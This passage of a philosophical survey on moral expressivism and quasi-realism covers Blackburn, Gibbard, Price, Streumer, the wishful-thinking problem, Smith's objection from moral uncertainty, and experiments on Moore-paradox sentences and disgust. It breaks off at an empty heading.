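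Ridge takes up that task in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015). He argues that Egan moves illegitimately between "could" and "would". The difference might matter because, even if no improvement *would* change Owen's mind, given the kind of person he is, it may still be true that an improvement *could* change it.

Another reply is that the guarantee is harmless. Egan worries that quasi-realists must be smug. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) suggests that we can ease this worry by looking at what is bad about smugness. A smug person doesn't listen to others and is too sure of himself. Owen need not be like that. He hasn't gone through every possible improvement, so he can't tell which of his views are stable, and the guarantee gives him no extra confidence in any of them.

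Bex-Priestley goes further in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (2018). He accepts that if expressivism is true, nobody can coherently think that he might be fundamentally mistaken, and that quasi-realism fails to that extent. But he thinks this has a benefit, because it gives us an argument against unhealthy moral scepticism. The fear that all our deepest moral views might be false, however well we think them through, would be incoherent. Many people seem to find this fear intelligible, though, so expressivists who take this line have to say that those people are confused.

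### Two kicks that differ only morally

Blackburn also thought that expressivists can explain supervenience and that realists cannot. Supervenience is the principle that acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If two people each kick a dog, and the two cases are alike in force, motive, results and every other non-moral respect, then one kick can't be wrong if the other is not. Nearly everyone accepts this principle, and someone who denied it would seem not to understand moral words.

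Blackburn built an argument against realism on this principle, in papers from 1971 onwards. It goes roughly like this:

1. No non-moral description of a kick settles, just by the meanings of the words, whether it is wrong.
2. So, as far as meanings go, there could be a world where every kick of that description is wrong, and a world where none is.
3. But the meanings rule out a mixed world, where some kicks of exactly that description are wrong and others are not.
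4. A realist has to explain why meanings permit both unmixed worlds but rule out the mixed one.

If wrongness is a property that a kick has in addition to its force, motive and results, it is hard to see why two kicks alike in all those respects couldn't differ in wrongness. Blackburn thought projectivists could easily explain why they can't. People judge acts to decide what to do and what to allow, and they can base those decisions only on features they can find in the acts. Someone who condemned only one of two identical kicks couldn't use that attitude to guide her choices, because she would have no way to tell which kick to avoid.

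Realists who model moral words on "water" have a good reply. People use "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in their lakes. The word's meaning doesn't settle which arrangement of atoms makes something water, but it does guarantee that if two samples are identical down to their atoms, either both are water or neither is. The same explanation works if "wrong" also refers to an underlying natural property. It doesn't help Moore, who has to say, without explanation, that things alike in every other way are also alike in his simple quality.

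Blackburn's own explanation is also incomplete. It shows that condemning only one of the kicks would be pointless. But people can do pointless things, whereas under supervenience the mixed world is impossible. *Saving Moral Realism* concludes that projectivism has no advantage over realism on this point.

### A natural property for planners

Allan Gibbard drew a different lesson from supervenience in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). He argued that anyone who plans coherently is committed to the claim that some natural property constitutes being the thing to do. This conclusion is surprising because Gibbard is an expressivist who explains moral judgements as plans.

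Suppose a woman named Mei could only ever be in three situations. In one, she passes a quiet dog, and she plans to walk on. In another, a dog blocks her door, and she plans to call its owner. In the third, a dog is attacking a child, and she plans to kick it. She has to pick out each act by its ordinary features, because if her plan were only to "do the thing to do", she wouldn't know which act that was. Consider the property that an act has if it is walking past a quiet dog, calling the owner of a dog that blocks the door, or kicking a dog that is attacking a child. This is a natural property, although an untidy one. In Mei's view, an act is the thing to do exactly when it has that property.

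The same reasoning applies to a plan for every possible situation, though the list would be much longer and perhaps infinite. Mei has no such plan, but every complete plan she could still adopt would commit her to there being some natural property of this kind. On Gibbard's account, she is therefore already committed to there being one, even if she has no idea which property it is.

Gibbard concluded that we should distinguish the concept of being the thing to do from the property it picks out. Suppose that Mei always plans to do what will produce the most pleasure. She thinks that being the thing to do *is* producing the most pleasure, much as being water is being H2O. Someone who disagrees with her understands the words but plans differently. So Moore was right that "good" doesn't mean the same as any natural description, but it doesn't follow that goodness is a special, non-natural property.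 A moral concept can be expressive even though the property it picks out is natural.

One can resist the last step. A straight-sided figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides, but having three angles still seems different from having three sides. Similarly, being the thing to do may go with a natural property in every possible case without being that property. Gibbard's argument also leaves it to each planner to say which property it is, so no scientist could settle the matter by examining the acts.

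If Gibbard is right, wrongness is a natural property, as robust as brownness, so Copp's test no longer separates expressivists from realists. Dreier's answer holds up better, because it turns on how expressivists explain what it is to judge a kick wrong. They can say that wrongness is causing needless pain, and even that dogs' pain causes people to judge kicking them wrong, but they still explain what that judgment is in terms of plans or disapproval.

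### Price's two notions of representation

Huw Price describes what expressivists deny in another way, by distinguishing two notions of representation. A fuel gauge e-represents the level in the tank, because its function is to vary with something in its environment. A judgement i-represents if it has the right role in reasoning, which means that people can give reasons for it, draw conclusions from it, and reject it because it conflicts with something else they accept.

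On this account, "Kicking dogs is wrong" i-represents because it follows from "Hurting animals for fun is wrong" and a few facts about dogs, and supports the conclusion that Petra ought to stop. Whether it also e-represents is a separate question. Petra reasons with "wrong" much as we do, even though her use of the word does not vary with the pain of animals, as ours may. Conversely, a program could track the islanders' verdicts about who is good without drawing any conclusions from them.

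Price thinks philosophers have gone wrong by using a single notion of representation both for behaving like a statement and for tracking something in the world. They see that moral sentences behave like statements, assume that statements must track something, and then search the world for whatever moral sentences track. An expressivist can say instead that moral sentences are statements in the full i-representational sense but don't function to track anything.

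But Price extends this approach to all language, a view he calls global expressivism. On this view, no part of language, not even the word "dog", gets its role in reasoning from a special relation of representing between words and things. This makes minimalism about truth and facts natural, because "true" then plays the same modest role everywhere. But expressivism then no longer sets moral words apart. They differ instead in that tracking the environment matters much less for "wrong" than for "dog", and this looks like a difference of degree. Number words are somewhere in between, since people reason with "seven" all the time but never physically encounter the number.

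### Copying the quasi-realist

In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can use Blackburn's methods too. These realists think that moral properties exist and that we could also ascribe all of them in non-moral terms. Critics often accuse them of relativism. On Boyd's theory, for example, Fred and Susan could both be right about lying, like Bob and Chris on the two Earths. Streumer starts from a view that looks even worse, on which "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever uses the word.

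Three things that people say about morals seem incompatible with this view. Quasi-realists can treat each of them as the expression of an attitude:

| What people say | Attitude it might express |
|---|---|
| People can be mistaken about whether something is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval when one gets new information |
| If one person thinks a thing is wrong and another thinks it is right, at least one of them is mistaken | Disapproval of one person approving and another disapproving of the same thing in response to the same facts |
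| This would have been wrong even if we had not thought so | Disapproval of doing it in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it |

A reductive realist can't say that these sentences express attitudes without describing anything, but Streumer points out that the realist can treat them the same way as "Lying is wrong". If "Lying is wrong" means that lying has the property of being disapproved of by the speaker, then "Lying would be wrong even if we had not thought so" can mean that the speaker disapproves of lying even in circumstances where people don't mind it. The sentence is then true when said by anyone who has that attitude, and the realist doesn't need minimalism to call it true.

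Fred and Susan still both seem to be right, since he disapproves of lying and she doesn't. Streumer's solution is that the "user" is whoever is assessing the judgement. When Fred assesses the two judgements, his own is true and Susan's is false, and when Susan assesses them, it is the other way round. A quasi-realist who accepts minimalism gets the same pattern.

Streumer then imagines two communities that are exactly alike, except that expressivism is true of one and this form of reductive realism is true of the other, and asks how you could find out which one you live in. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same sentences true. If you ask them whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, people in both will say no, and tell you that lying undermines trust. Streumer doubts that you could tell the communities apart by how strongly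 moral judgements motivate people. You might expect stronger motivation in the expressivist community, because a moral judgement there is an attitude and not a belief about one, but expressivists have to allow that people sometimes don't act on their moral judgements. He suspects that the difference between the communities is not philosophically important and that we could leave it to linguists.

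People who are mistaken about their own attitudes may provide a better test. Ana, discussed earlier, sees a drowning child after her psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. In the reductive realist's community, she might believe that letting the child drown isn't wrong, because she believes she doesn't disapprove of it. In the expressivist's community, she thinks it is wrong, because she does disapprove. Streumer considers a similar mismatch, in which someone thinks that lying is wrong without disapproving of it, and replies that such mistakes would be very unusual and hard to recognise in practice. That may be so, but even a rare difference can show which theory is true.

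Robust realists, who think that some moral properties cannot be described in non-moral terms, want to say that Fred's judgement, assessed from Fred's point of view, and Susan's, assessed from hers, cannot both be true. Neither expressivism nor Streumer's version of reductive realism rules out that both are true when assessed in this way, although nobody in either community has a point of view from which both are true. Streumer therefore counts both theories as forms of what he calls perspectivalism, and thinks the important question may be whether perspectivalism is true. He also admits that robust realists could use his argument against Blackburn's methods, by saying that something must be wrong with them if they can rescue even the view that "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the person using the word.

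## Drawing conclusions from an attitude, and being unsure what is wrong

People often use moral judgements to work out matters of fact. Suppose Tom trusts Ruth never to do anything wrong. He decides that opening her sister's letter would have been wrong, and concludes that Ruth didn't open it. In *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, Dorr (2002) argued that expressivists cannot explain why such reasoning is rational, even if they can explain why it is valid.

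Dorr's own example is a man called Edgar, who accepts on the authority of others that if lying is wrong, liars will face punishment after death. Edgar has no settled view about whether lying is wrong, and too little evidence to believe that any punishment awaits liars. After thinking about lying for a while, he comes to accept that it is wrong, and he concludes that liars will face punishment. Long, in *Non-Cognitivism and the Problem of Moral-Based Epistemic Reasons*, sets out Dorr's argument in steps, which in a slightly simplified form are:

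1. Before Edgar accepted that lying is wrong, it was irrational for him to believe that liars will face punishment.
2. If expressivism is true, only his attitudes changed when he accepted that lying is wrong.
3. A change of attitude alone cannot make it rational to believe something that it was irrational to believe before.
4. So if expressivism is true, it is still irrational for Edgar to believe that liars will face punishment.
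5. But it is rational for him to believe this once he has accepted both premises.
6. Therefore, expressivism is false.

The third step rests on cases like this one, which *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism* (Guan 2014) takes from Robert Mabrito. Jennifer has no reason to expect a promotion, but when her circumstances change and she suddenly needs the extra money, she comes to believe she will be promoted. Rachel, by contrast, believes her friend John is either in the library or in his office. She hears he isn't in the library and concludes that he is in his office. Edgar seems to reason like Rachel, but Dorr thinks expressivists have to group him with Jennifer.

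### Why validity is not enough

If expressivists solve the embedding problem, they can say that Edgar would be inconsistent if he accepted both premises and denied the conclusion. But he could also avoid the inconsistency by giving up a premise. *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking* (Schroeder 2009) gives the example of someone who says "If the moon is made of green cheese, then I'm a billy goat". If that speaker found out that the moon was made of green cheese, he should withdraw the remark, not conclude that he is a goat. Dorr asks why Edgar may reasonably accept the conclusion instead of giving up a premise.

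Gibbard's model uses pairs of worlds and norms. Liars either face punishment in the afterlife or they don't, and norms either forbid lying or allow it, so there are four pairs. Edgar's "if" sentence rules out the pair in which the norms forbid lying and liars escape punishment. When he adopts norms against lying, he also rules out both pairs in which the norms allow it. In the only pair left, liars face punishment. The model gives the right conclusion, but the difficulty is that Edgar has ruled out a way the afterlife could be just by changing his norms.

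Some expressivist theories avoid this problem. An expressivist about "probably" may say that thinking it will probably rain is just being more than 50% confident that it will. She still has to explain what "probably" means after "if", but nobody objects to basing a belief on a degree of confidence. Schroeder adds that hybrid theories can also avoid the problem, because on those theories Edgar gains an ordinary belief along with his disapproval.

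### Looking for other evidence

David Enoch replied in 2003 that Edgar gains some ordinary evidence when he comes to disapprove of lying: the fact that he disapproves of it. Enoch tried to show that whatever justifies Edgar in accepting his "if" sentence also justifies him in accepting "If I disapprove of lying, liars will face punishment". Suppose Edgar learned that thieves, cheats and murderers all face punishment, and concluded that all wrongdoers do. He disapproves of theft, cheating and murder, so the same cases seem to show that everyone who does what he disapproves of will face punishment.

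Schroeder gives three reasons why the second generalisation may fail when the first holds. First, Edgar may think that an act is wrong without noticing that he disapproves of it. Second, he may be mistaken about his attitudes, as Ana was about her desires. If he wrongly believes that he disapproves of pornography, and thinks its viewers go unpunished, he has a counterexample to the second generalisation but not to the first. Third, the same observations can support one generalisation better than another. Someone who has watched many eagles fly can conclude that eagles fly, but not that all birds do. Enoch's method would also let Edgar reach the conceited conclusion that acts are wrong exactly when he disapproves of them.

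Lenman (2003), in *Noncognitivism and Wishfulness*, argued that expressivists can make good sense of many such inferences, and that realists, too, should doubt the rest. In his example, someone believes that Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments, and thinks that breaking them is always wrong and that nothing else is. She can infer that Derek never does wrong. She also thinks that looking at a woman with lust breaks the Commandments and is therefore wrong, so she concludes that Derek never does it. But she didn't need the moral steps, because this conclusion already follows from her factual beliefs that Derek never breaks the Commandments and that such looks do break them.

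This works for people who derive all their moral views from a general theory, but, as Schroeder objects, most people have no such theory. Tom may be sure that opening the letter was wrong without being able to say what all wrong acts have in common. He knows that wrong acts are wrong because of their ordinary features, but he doesn't know exactly which features matter. Lenman would have to call Tom irrational unless Tom's other beliefs already show that Ruth didn't open the letter.

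Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, objects to both replies by distinguishing having good evidence for a belief from basing the belief on it. A woman may have a forecast of rain on her phone but base her belief that it will rain on a dream. The forecast doesn't make her belief reasonable if she ignores it. Similarly, Edgar bases his belief that liars will face punishment on his acceptance that lying is wrong. Since he didn't use the second argument available to him, it doesn't show that he reasoned well.

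### Whether Edgar's reasoning is wishful

Other philosophers deny that expressivism makes Edgar's reasoning any worse. According to Guan, Mark Budolfson asked what evidence Edgar gains if realism is true. In Guan's version of the story, Edgar has only read a philosophy book and reflected on his moral commitments, so on either view he has observed nothing new about the afterlife. If "evidence" also covers information gained by reflection, Budolfson thinks that an expressivist who has solved the embedding problem can say that Edgar has gained some too. Budolfson is right about observation but less convincing about reflection. A realist can say that Edgar has discovered a fact about lying, but an expressivist can say this only in a thin sense, and Dorr doubts that a thin fact can support a belief about the afterlife.

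In 2013, Mabrito questioned the rule behind Dorr's third step. Dorr's rule is that a belief can become justified only if the person's other beliefs or evidence change. Mabrito's alternative is that it can do so only if the person comes to accept claims that entail it, or gets evidence that supports it. Both rules imply that Jennifer's belief is unjustified and allow Rachel's inference, so cases like Jennifer's give us no reason to prefer Dorr's rule. But Mabrito's rule also allows Edgar's inference, because he has come to accept two claims that entail his conclusion.

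But passing Mabrito's test doesn't make a belief rational. Long imagines someone who reasons, "If I hope my proposal will be accepted, it will succeed. I do hope it will be accepted. Therefore, it will succeed." His premises entail his conclusion, but this is clearly wishful thinking. He goes wrong when he accepts the "if" sentence, since he has no reason to think that hoping brings success. Long concludes that if Edgar's reasoning is wishful, Edgar also went wrong when he accepted his "if" sentence. The dispute then depends on whether he can have good reason to accept it.

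Patterson rejects Mabrito's defence too, because Edgar still bases a belief on an attitude, and Patterson thinks attitudes are the wrong kind of thing to base beliefs on. But the two sides disagree about this very point. Hengst argues that under certain conditions people can be justified in basing factual beliefs on desire-like states. Schroeder also points out that in real wishful thinking, someone believes a thing because they want it to be so. Edgar disapproves of lying, but he need not want anyone to suffer for it, and he may even be a habitual liar who dreads the conclusion.

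So expressivists do best to reject Dorr's third step, but they still have to say what counts as evidence for a moral judgement, or for an "if" sentence that is half moral and half factual. Schroeder thinks nobody has worked out an expressivist account of this. He compares the situation to that of mathematicians who had to work with an intuitive idea of continuity before anyone had defined it. Guan concludes that Dorr has made the embedding problem harder, because a solution now has to explain why it is rational to believe the conclusion as well as why it follows.

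Long has a different objection. If someone asks why we should believe that liars will face punishment, "Because lying is wrong" is at least a coherent answer, but "Because boo to lying" is not. However, "If boo to lying, liars will face punishment" isn't coherent either. Long grants for the sake of argument that expressivists have explained what "wrong" means after "if", and an expressivist who can do that has already shown that "wrong" differs from "boo".

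If expressivists can explain how people draw conclusions from an attitude, the explanation could also weaken their argument from motivation, which depends on distinguishing beliefs from the states that move people to act. If disapproval can support a belief about the afterlife and also move Edgar to stop lying, a critic can ask why it doesn't count as a belief that motivates.

### Certain but minor, grave but doubtful

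Edgar goes straight from having no view to accepting that lying is wrong, but people are often only fairly sure about moral questions. Michael Smith based an objection to expressivism on this in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). He distinguished three ways judgements about what is good or desirable can vary. Certainty, which Smith called certitude, is how confident a person is in the judgement. Importance is how good or bad she takes the thing to be. Robustness is how well her confidence would survive new information.

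For example, Maya might make these two judgements:

| Maya's judgement | Certainty | Importance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue is wrong | 99% | Slight | High, since she can't imagine what would change her mind |
| Eating meat is wrong | 10% | Very great, if it is wrong at all | Low, since one good argument might sway her |

Suppose she would pay £5 to avoid doing something that she was certain was as bad as jumping a queue, and £50 to avoid something that she was certain was as bad as she fears eating meat may be. If she multiplies each amount by her certainty, she gets:

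Queue: 0.99 × £5 = £4.95

Meat: 0.10 × £50 = £5.00

She is about equally motivated to avoid jumping queues and to avoid eating meat, so someone who knew only how strong her motives were could not tell the two judgements apart. But an argument that removed all her doubts would hardly change her motive to avoid jumping queues, while it would make her motive to avoid meat ten times as strong.

A cognitivist can explain this easily. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Metaethical Implications* that how strongly someone believes a moral claim can vary independently of how much importance the claim gives to an act. But according to Smith, a desire has only strength and the stability of that strength over time. Stability can account for robustness, which leaves strength to account for both certainty and importance, and Maya's case shows that it can't account for both.

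Smith considered whether a moral judgement might be a desire to have a certain desire. Importance could then be the strength of the desire that the person wants to have, and certainty the strength of her desire to have it. He objected that certainty and importance could just as well be assigned the other way round. The proposal would also imply that certainty always outweighs importance, because a desire that someone merely wants to have doesn't yet move her. But a small chance of doing something terrible sometimes, though not always, outweighs near certainty of doing something slightly wrong.

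### Advice from an improved self

Expressivists answered Smith by bringing in ordinary beliefs. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) imagined an improved version of himself who was very clever and knew all the facts. Lenman was quite sure that this self would want him to give up smoking, but had no idea whether it would want him to get married. On his account, certainty is a person's confidence that her improved self would want her to do something, and importance is how strongly it would want this. Maya is 10% confident that her improved self would want her to give up meat, but thinks that if it did, it would want this very much.

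Maya's actual desire to follow this advice may be weak, and Lenman used this to explain weakness of will. The account remains expressivist because the word "improved" expresses an attitude. Maya favours doing what a clever and well-informed version of herself would want, while a religious believer might favour what a more obedient version of himself would want.

Ridge (2003) gave a similar answer in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. On his account, someone who calls an act good expresses both approval of whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend and a belief that this advisor would recommend the act. Smith's theory also refers to an ideal advisor, but requires the advisor to be fully informed and to have coherent desires. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect who thought that reason and knowledge were deeply harmful. They might have regarded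 their fully informed selves as satanic, but they seem to have understood the word "good". Ridge therefore lets each speaker's attitudes determine which advisor counts as ideal.

Ridge gives an example in which certainty and importance favor different choices. Someone may think that her ideal advisor would value pleasure more than knowledge if he valued pleasure at all, but be much less sure that he would value pleasure than that he would value knowledge. She may then reasonably choose knowledge, much as a person may prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely bigger one.

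This account is better at explaining doubts about how to apply a moral standard than doubts about the standard itself. Suppose Maya's ideal advisor cares only about reducing suffering. She can be unsure whether he would tell her to give up meat, but it is hard to see how she could be unsure whether reducing suffering is all that matters. Ridge admitted that certainty raises a problem, but replied that it affects only a narrow range of judgements, and that it isn't clear whether ordinary people have degrees of confidence in their most basic standards. But a student who has read Mill and Kant, and is now fairly sure that Mill was right, seems to have this kind of confidence.

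Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued in 2009 that neither Lenman nor Ridge had accounted properly for moral certainty. Doubt about basic standards is the hardest case for both of them. Lenman could say that Maya is unsure whether her improved self would still approve of being clever and well informed. He joked that people with the qualities we admire may come to think those qualities are overrated. But Maya may be sure that her improved self would go on caring only about suffering and still wonder whether that self would be right. Egan's objection to Blackburn, that a person can doubt even views that would survive every improvement, also applies here.

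### Strongly for a little blame

In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that any form of expressivism with a chance of solving the embedding problem can also answer Smith. He uses Schroeder's account, on which to think that an act is wrong is to be for blaming people for it. How strongly someone is for blaming represents certainty, how much blame they are for represents importance, and the two can vary separately. Maya is strongly for blaming people a little for jumping queues, and weakly for blaming people a lot for eating meat.

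Because this answer doesn't rely on beliefs about an advisor, it also applies to basic standards. The student can be strongly for blaming people who cause avoidable suffering and weakly for blaming people who break Kant's rules. But the difficulties with Schroeder's account also apply to this answer. Bykvist and Olson also criticised Sepielli's answer in 2012.

It is also unclear why the strength of an attitude that moves people should measure their confidence. If Maya becomes depressed, all her motives may weaken while she remains just as sure that jumping queues is wrong. Sepielli could say that being for is not the same as felt motivation, but then he would have to explain what the strength of being for consists in.

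*Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead treats moral doubt as a conflict between a person's attitudes, not as an uncertain belief. On this view, Maya is unsure about meat because she is partly against eating it and partly not. This fits many moral doubts well, but people can also feel torn when they are certain. A man may know that he ought to have his sick dog put down and still have strong feelings against doing it.

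### Do moral doubts obey the rules of probability?

In a later paper, Ridge says that he is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. He can make this comparison without numbers, but measuring certainty in numbers adds further rules. If Maya is 10% sure that eating meat is wrong, she should be 90% sure that it isn't. Julia Staffel has argued that expressivists need to find an attitude that comes in degrees and also explain why those degrees should obey rules like this one, as degrees of belief should. She examines whether they can adapt the standard arguments about belief to explain this.

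One such argument uses bets. Suppose Maya is 60% sure that eating meat is wrong and 60% sure that it isn't. She should then be willing to pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it is wrong, and 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it isn't. She pays £1.20 and gets back £1, so she loses 20p whatever the answer is. But nobody can settle these bets to everyone's satisfaction. An expressivist can reply that Maya would lose money whoever settled them, and that her willingness to accept both shows that her attitudes don't fit together.

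The other argument is about accuracy. Give a true claim the value 1 and a false one the value 0, and measure error by adding up the squared distances between these values and Maya's degrees of confidence. If eating meat is wrong, her error is:

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

Her error is also 0.52 if eating meat is not wrong. If she were 50% sure of each claim, her error would be 0.50 in either case, so she can be sure that her present degrees of confidence are less accurate than they could be. This is a good reason to change them if they are meant to match the facts. An expressivist can call moral claims true in the thin sense, but still has to explain why disapproval should aim at accuracy.

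The main answers to Smith therefore solve different parts of the problem. All of them can treat robustness as the stability of certainty.

| Answer | What certainty is | What importance is | Does it cover doubt about basic standards? | Why follow the rules of probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenman | Confidence about what an improved self would want | How strongly it would want this | Only as doubt about whether the improved self would endorse itself | Certainty is confidence in an ordinary belief |
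| Ridge (2003) | Confidence about what an ideal advisor would recommend | How strongly the advisor would approve | No | Certainty is confidence in an ordinary belief |
| Sepielli | Strength of being for blaming | Amount of blame | Yes | This needs a separate argument |

Edgar's problem also arises for degrees of confidence. Suppose he is certain that if lying is wrong, liars will be punished in the afterlife, and he is 60% sure that lying is wrong. He gives zero probability to lying being wrong and liars escaping punishment, so the rules of probability require him to be at least 60% sure that liars will be punished. On Lenman's and Ridge's accounts, his 60% is confidence in an ordinary belief about an advisor, which could support a belief about the afterlife if he had reason to think that punishment follows the advisor's standards. On Sepielli's account, the 60% is the strength of an attitude,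 and Dorr can ask why that should make punishment any more likely.

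## Experiments on moral sentences and moral feelings

Expressivists and projectivists make claims about ordinary people, so psychologists and linguists can test some of these claims. Until recently, philosophers mostly relied on what sounded odd or reasonable to them.

### A sentence that ought to sound absurd

G. E. Moore noticed that it is strange to say "It is raining but I don't believe it," while "It is raining but Ann doesn't believe it" is fine. Philosophers call sentences like the first Moore paradoxes. The usual explanation is that asserting something commits the speaker to believing it, and here the speaker also denies believing it.

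Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, used the paradox to test expressivism. Many expressivists say that "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in exactly the way that "It is raining" expresses a belief. Schroeder relied on this comparison to defend expressivists against the charge that they are really subjectivists. If the comparison is right, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as absurd as "It is raining but I don't believe it."

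Woods first showed that words can produce this kind of absurdity without asserting anything. A baseball fan who shouts "Go Red Sox!" and adds that she doesn't support the Red Sox makes no sense. Neither does someone who says "Would that everyone loved the beautiful" and then denies wishing for it. But Woods heard nothing similar in the sentence about murder. We wouldn't let the speaker look after our children, but we would know what he meant. According to Woods, three claims therefore conflict:

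1. Moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval in exactly the way other sentences express beliefs.
2. If a sentence expresses a state of mind, it sounds absurd to add that one isn't in that state.
3. "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" doesn't sound absurd in this way.

Woods gives up the first claim. An expressivist who does the same needs a new account of what it is to express an attitude, and a new answer to the charge of subjectivism.

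Some expressivists reply that the sentence does sound odd. Woods thinks it sounds odd because most people who call murder wrong also disapprove of it, so hearers expect the speaker to disapprove. If so, the speaker strongly hints at disapproval, but disapproval is not part of what "wrong" means.

Another reply is that the speaker, like Ayer's anthropologist, is using "wrong" to mean what society condemns. Woods answers that "delicious" can also be used to report other people's tastes, but "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" still sounds absurd unless something in the conversation suggests that use.

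Expressivists could also say that moral sentences express a different attitude. Joyce had earlier claimed that it is absurd to call an act wrong while denying that one subscribes to any standard that rules it out. Woods suspects that people take "subscribing to a standard that rules out murder" to mean "believing that murder is wrong". If so, the example is no evidence against Gibbard's theory either.

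### Asking native speakers

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers whether such sentences make sense. They ran a preliminary study and three main ones. In the preliminary study, with 49 people in the analysis, they compared "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" with a similar sentence about murder being common. Both kinds of sentence were worse with "I" as the subject of "think" than with "Ann", and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between them. They could therefore use the "think" sentences with "wrong" as a standard of comparison.

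The main studies used four types of sentence, shown here for eating meat:

| | "Think" | "Disapprove" |
|---|---|---|
| **First person** | Eating meat is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong | Eating meat is wrong but I don't disapprove of it |
| **Third person** | Eating meat is wrong but Ann doesn't think that it is wrong | Eating meat is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it |

Each participant judged all four types for murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", sixteen sentences in all. The variety mattered because someone might reject a sentence about murder only on the grounds that everyone ought to disapprove of it. The researchers excluded people who accepted more than half of the first-person "think" sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones, since they showed no sensitivity to Moore's paradox.

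| Study | Recruited | Analysed | Words added | How often people accepted the first-person "disapprove" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 48 | None | No different from chance |
| 2 | 100 | 53 | "under any circumstance" | Below chance |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | "that's my opinion" | Below chance |

In all three studies, people accepted first-person sentences less often than third-person ones, but the difference was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". So Woods was right that denying disapproval is less absurd than denying belief. Many people still find something wrong with denying disapproval, and the problem depends on the speaker talking about herself, as in Moore's paradox.

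The added words tested two possible explanations of why some people accept the sentence. The first is that they take "Murder is wrong" to mean that murder is usually wrong, which allows exceptions. Adding "under any circumstance" should rule out this reading, but it didn't significantly widen the gap between "I" and "Bill". The second is that they take the speaker to be giving society's opinion. The wording "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it" rules out this reading, and the gap was significantly wider with it than in Study 1.

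This weakens Woods's argument about broccoli. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén suggest that people more easily hear "wrong" than "delicious" as expressing someone else's opinion. "Around here, eating pork is wrong" sounds more natural than "Around here, pork is delicious", perhaps because we readily attribute moral views to whole societies but expect a taste to belong to a particular person.

The exclusions weaken the comparisons. The researchers kept only people who noticed the problem with the "think" sentences, but applied no such test to the "disapprove" sentences. This would tend to make the "think" contrast look stronger. They also excluded 32 of 80 people in Study 1 but only 6 of 60 in Study 3, so the two groups may have differed in how carefully they read. Randomly assigning people from one group to read the sentences with or without "that's my opinion" would be more convincing.

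### Where the oddness comes from

Even if the results hold up, they don't show that "wrong" expresses disapproval as part of its meaning. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén compare the link between "wrong" and disapproval with other ways a sentence can convey something.

"Murder is wrong" does not seem to entail that the speaker disapproves of murder in the way that "Jakob had coffee" entails that someone had coffee. "If Jakob had coffee and no one had coffee, then..." is absurd, but "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it, then..." makes sense. This is also evidence against the simplest subjectivism, because if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", the second supposition would be contradictory too.

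The speaker also doesn't seem to take her disapproval for granted when she says "Murder is wrong", because "Murder is not wrong" doesn't suggest that she disapproves of murder. By contrast, someone who says "Jakob has stopped smoking" takes it for granted that he used to smoke, and "Jakob hasn't stopped smoking" also suggests that he used to.

Woods's own explanation was that the speaker only hints at disapproval. But speakers can usually withdraw hints easily. Someone who says "Marcin ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left some, but can add "in fact he ate all of them." It is harder to call something wrong and then add "but I don't disapprove of it." Still, some hints may be harder to withdraw than others, and Soria-Ruiz and Franzén leave open whether the link between "wrong" and disapproval belongs to the word's meaning or to what hearers expect of people who use it. They suggest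 testing moral sentences alongside clear cases of entailment and hinting.

Hybrid theorists could say that the sentence is only partly absurd because the speaker denies having the attitude but still asserts the description. However, Woods points out that if competent speakers must use "wrong" to express the attitude, they should still find it absurd to deny having that attitude.

The experiments tested only disapproval. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" is clearly acceptable, and they count this against theories based on plans. But Gibbard explained "wrong" in terms of when guilt and resentment are rational. A fairer test of his view would be "Murder is wrong, but it makes no sense for murderers to feel guilty or for anyone to resent them", which does sound strange.

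### From feelings to judgements

None of this bears on projectivism, since people could project their feelings onto acts whatever "wrong" means. Joyce claims that people experience morality as objective and that their attitudes cause this experience. In *Further problems with projectivism*, Pölzler (2016) calls the first claim the experiential hypothesis and the second the causal hypothesis. Joyce also warned that projection might explain a particular moral judgement without explaining moral judgements in general.

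Most experiments have addressed the causal hypothesis, and most of those have used disgust. Rotten meat can disgust someone who isn't thinking about wrongdoing. If that disgust made her judge a bribe more harshly, the feeling itself would seem to be responsible. The effects of anger are harder to interpret, because anger usually involves the thought that someone has done wrong, and that thought could explain the harsher judgment.

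Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three ways in which disgust and moral judgement could be related:

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Judging an act wrong makes people feel disgust |
| Amplification | Disgust makes people judge wrong acts more harshly |
| Moralization | Disgust makes people condemn acts they would otherwise find innocent |

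Projectivists need evidence of something like amplification or moralization. Evidence of elicitation doesn't support their view, because a realist can easily accept that people who notice a wrong are disgusted by it.

### Hypnosis and bad smells

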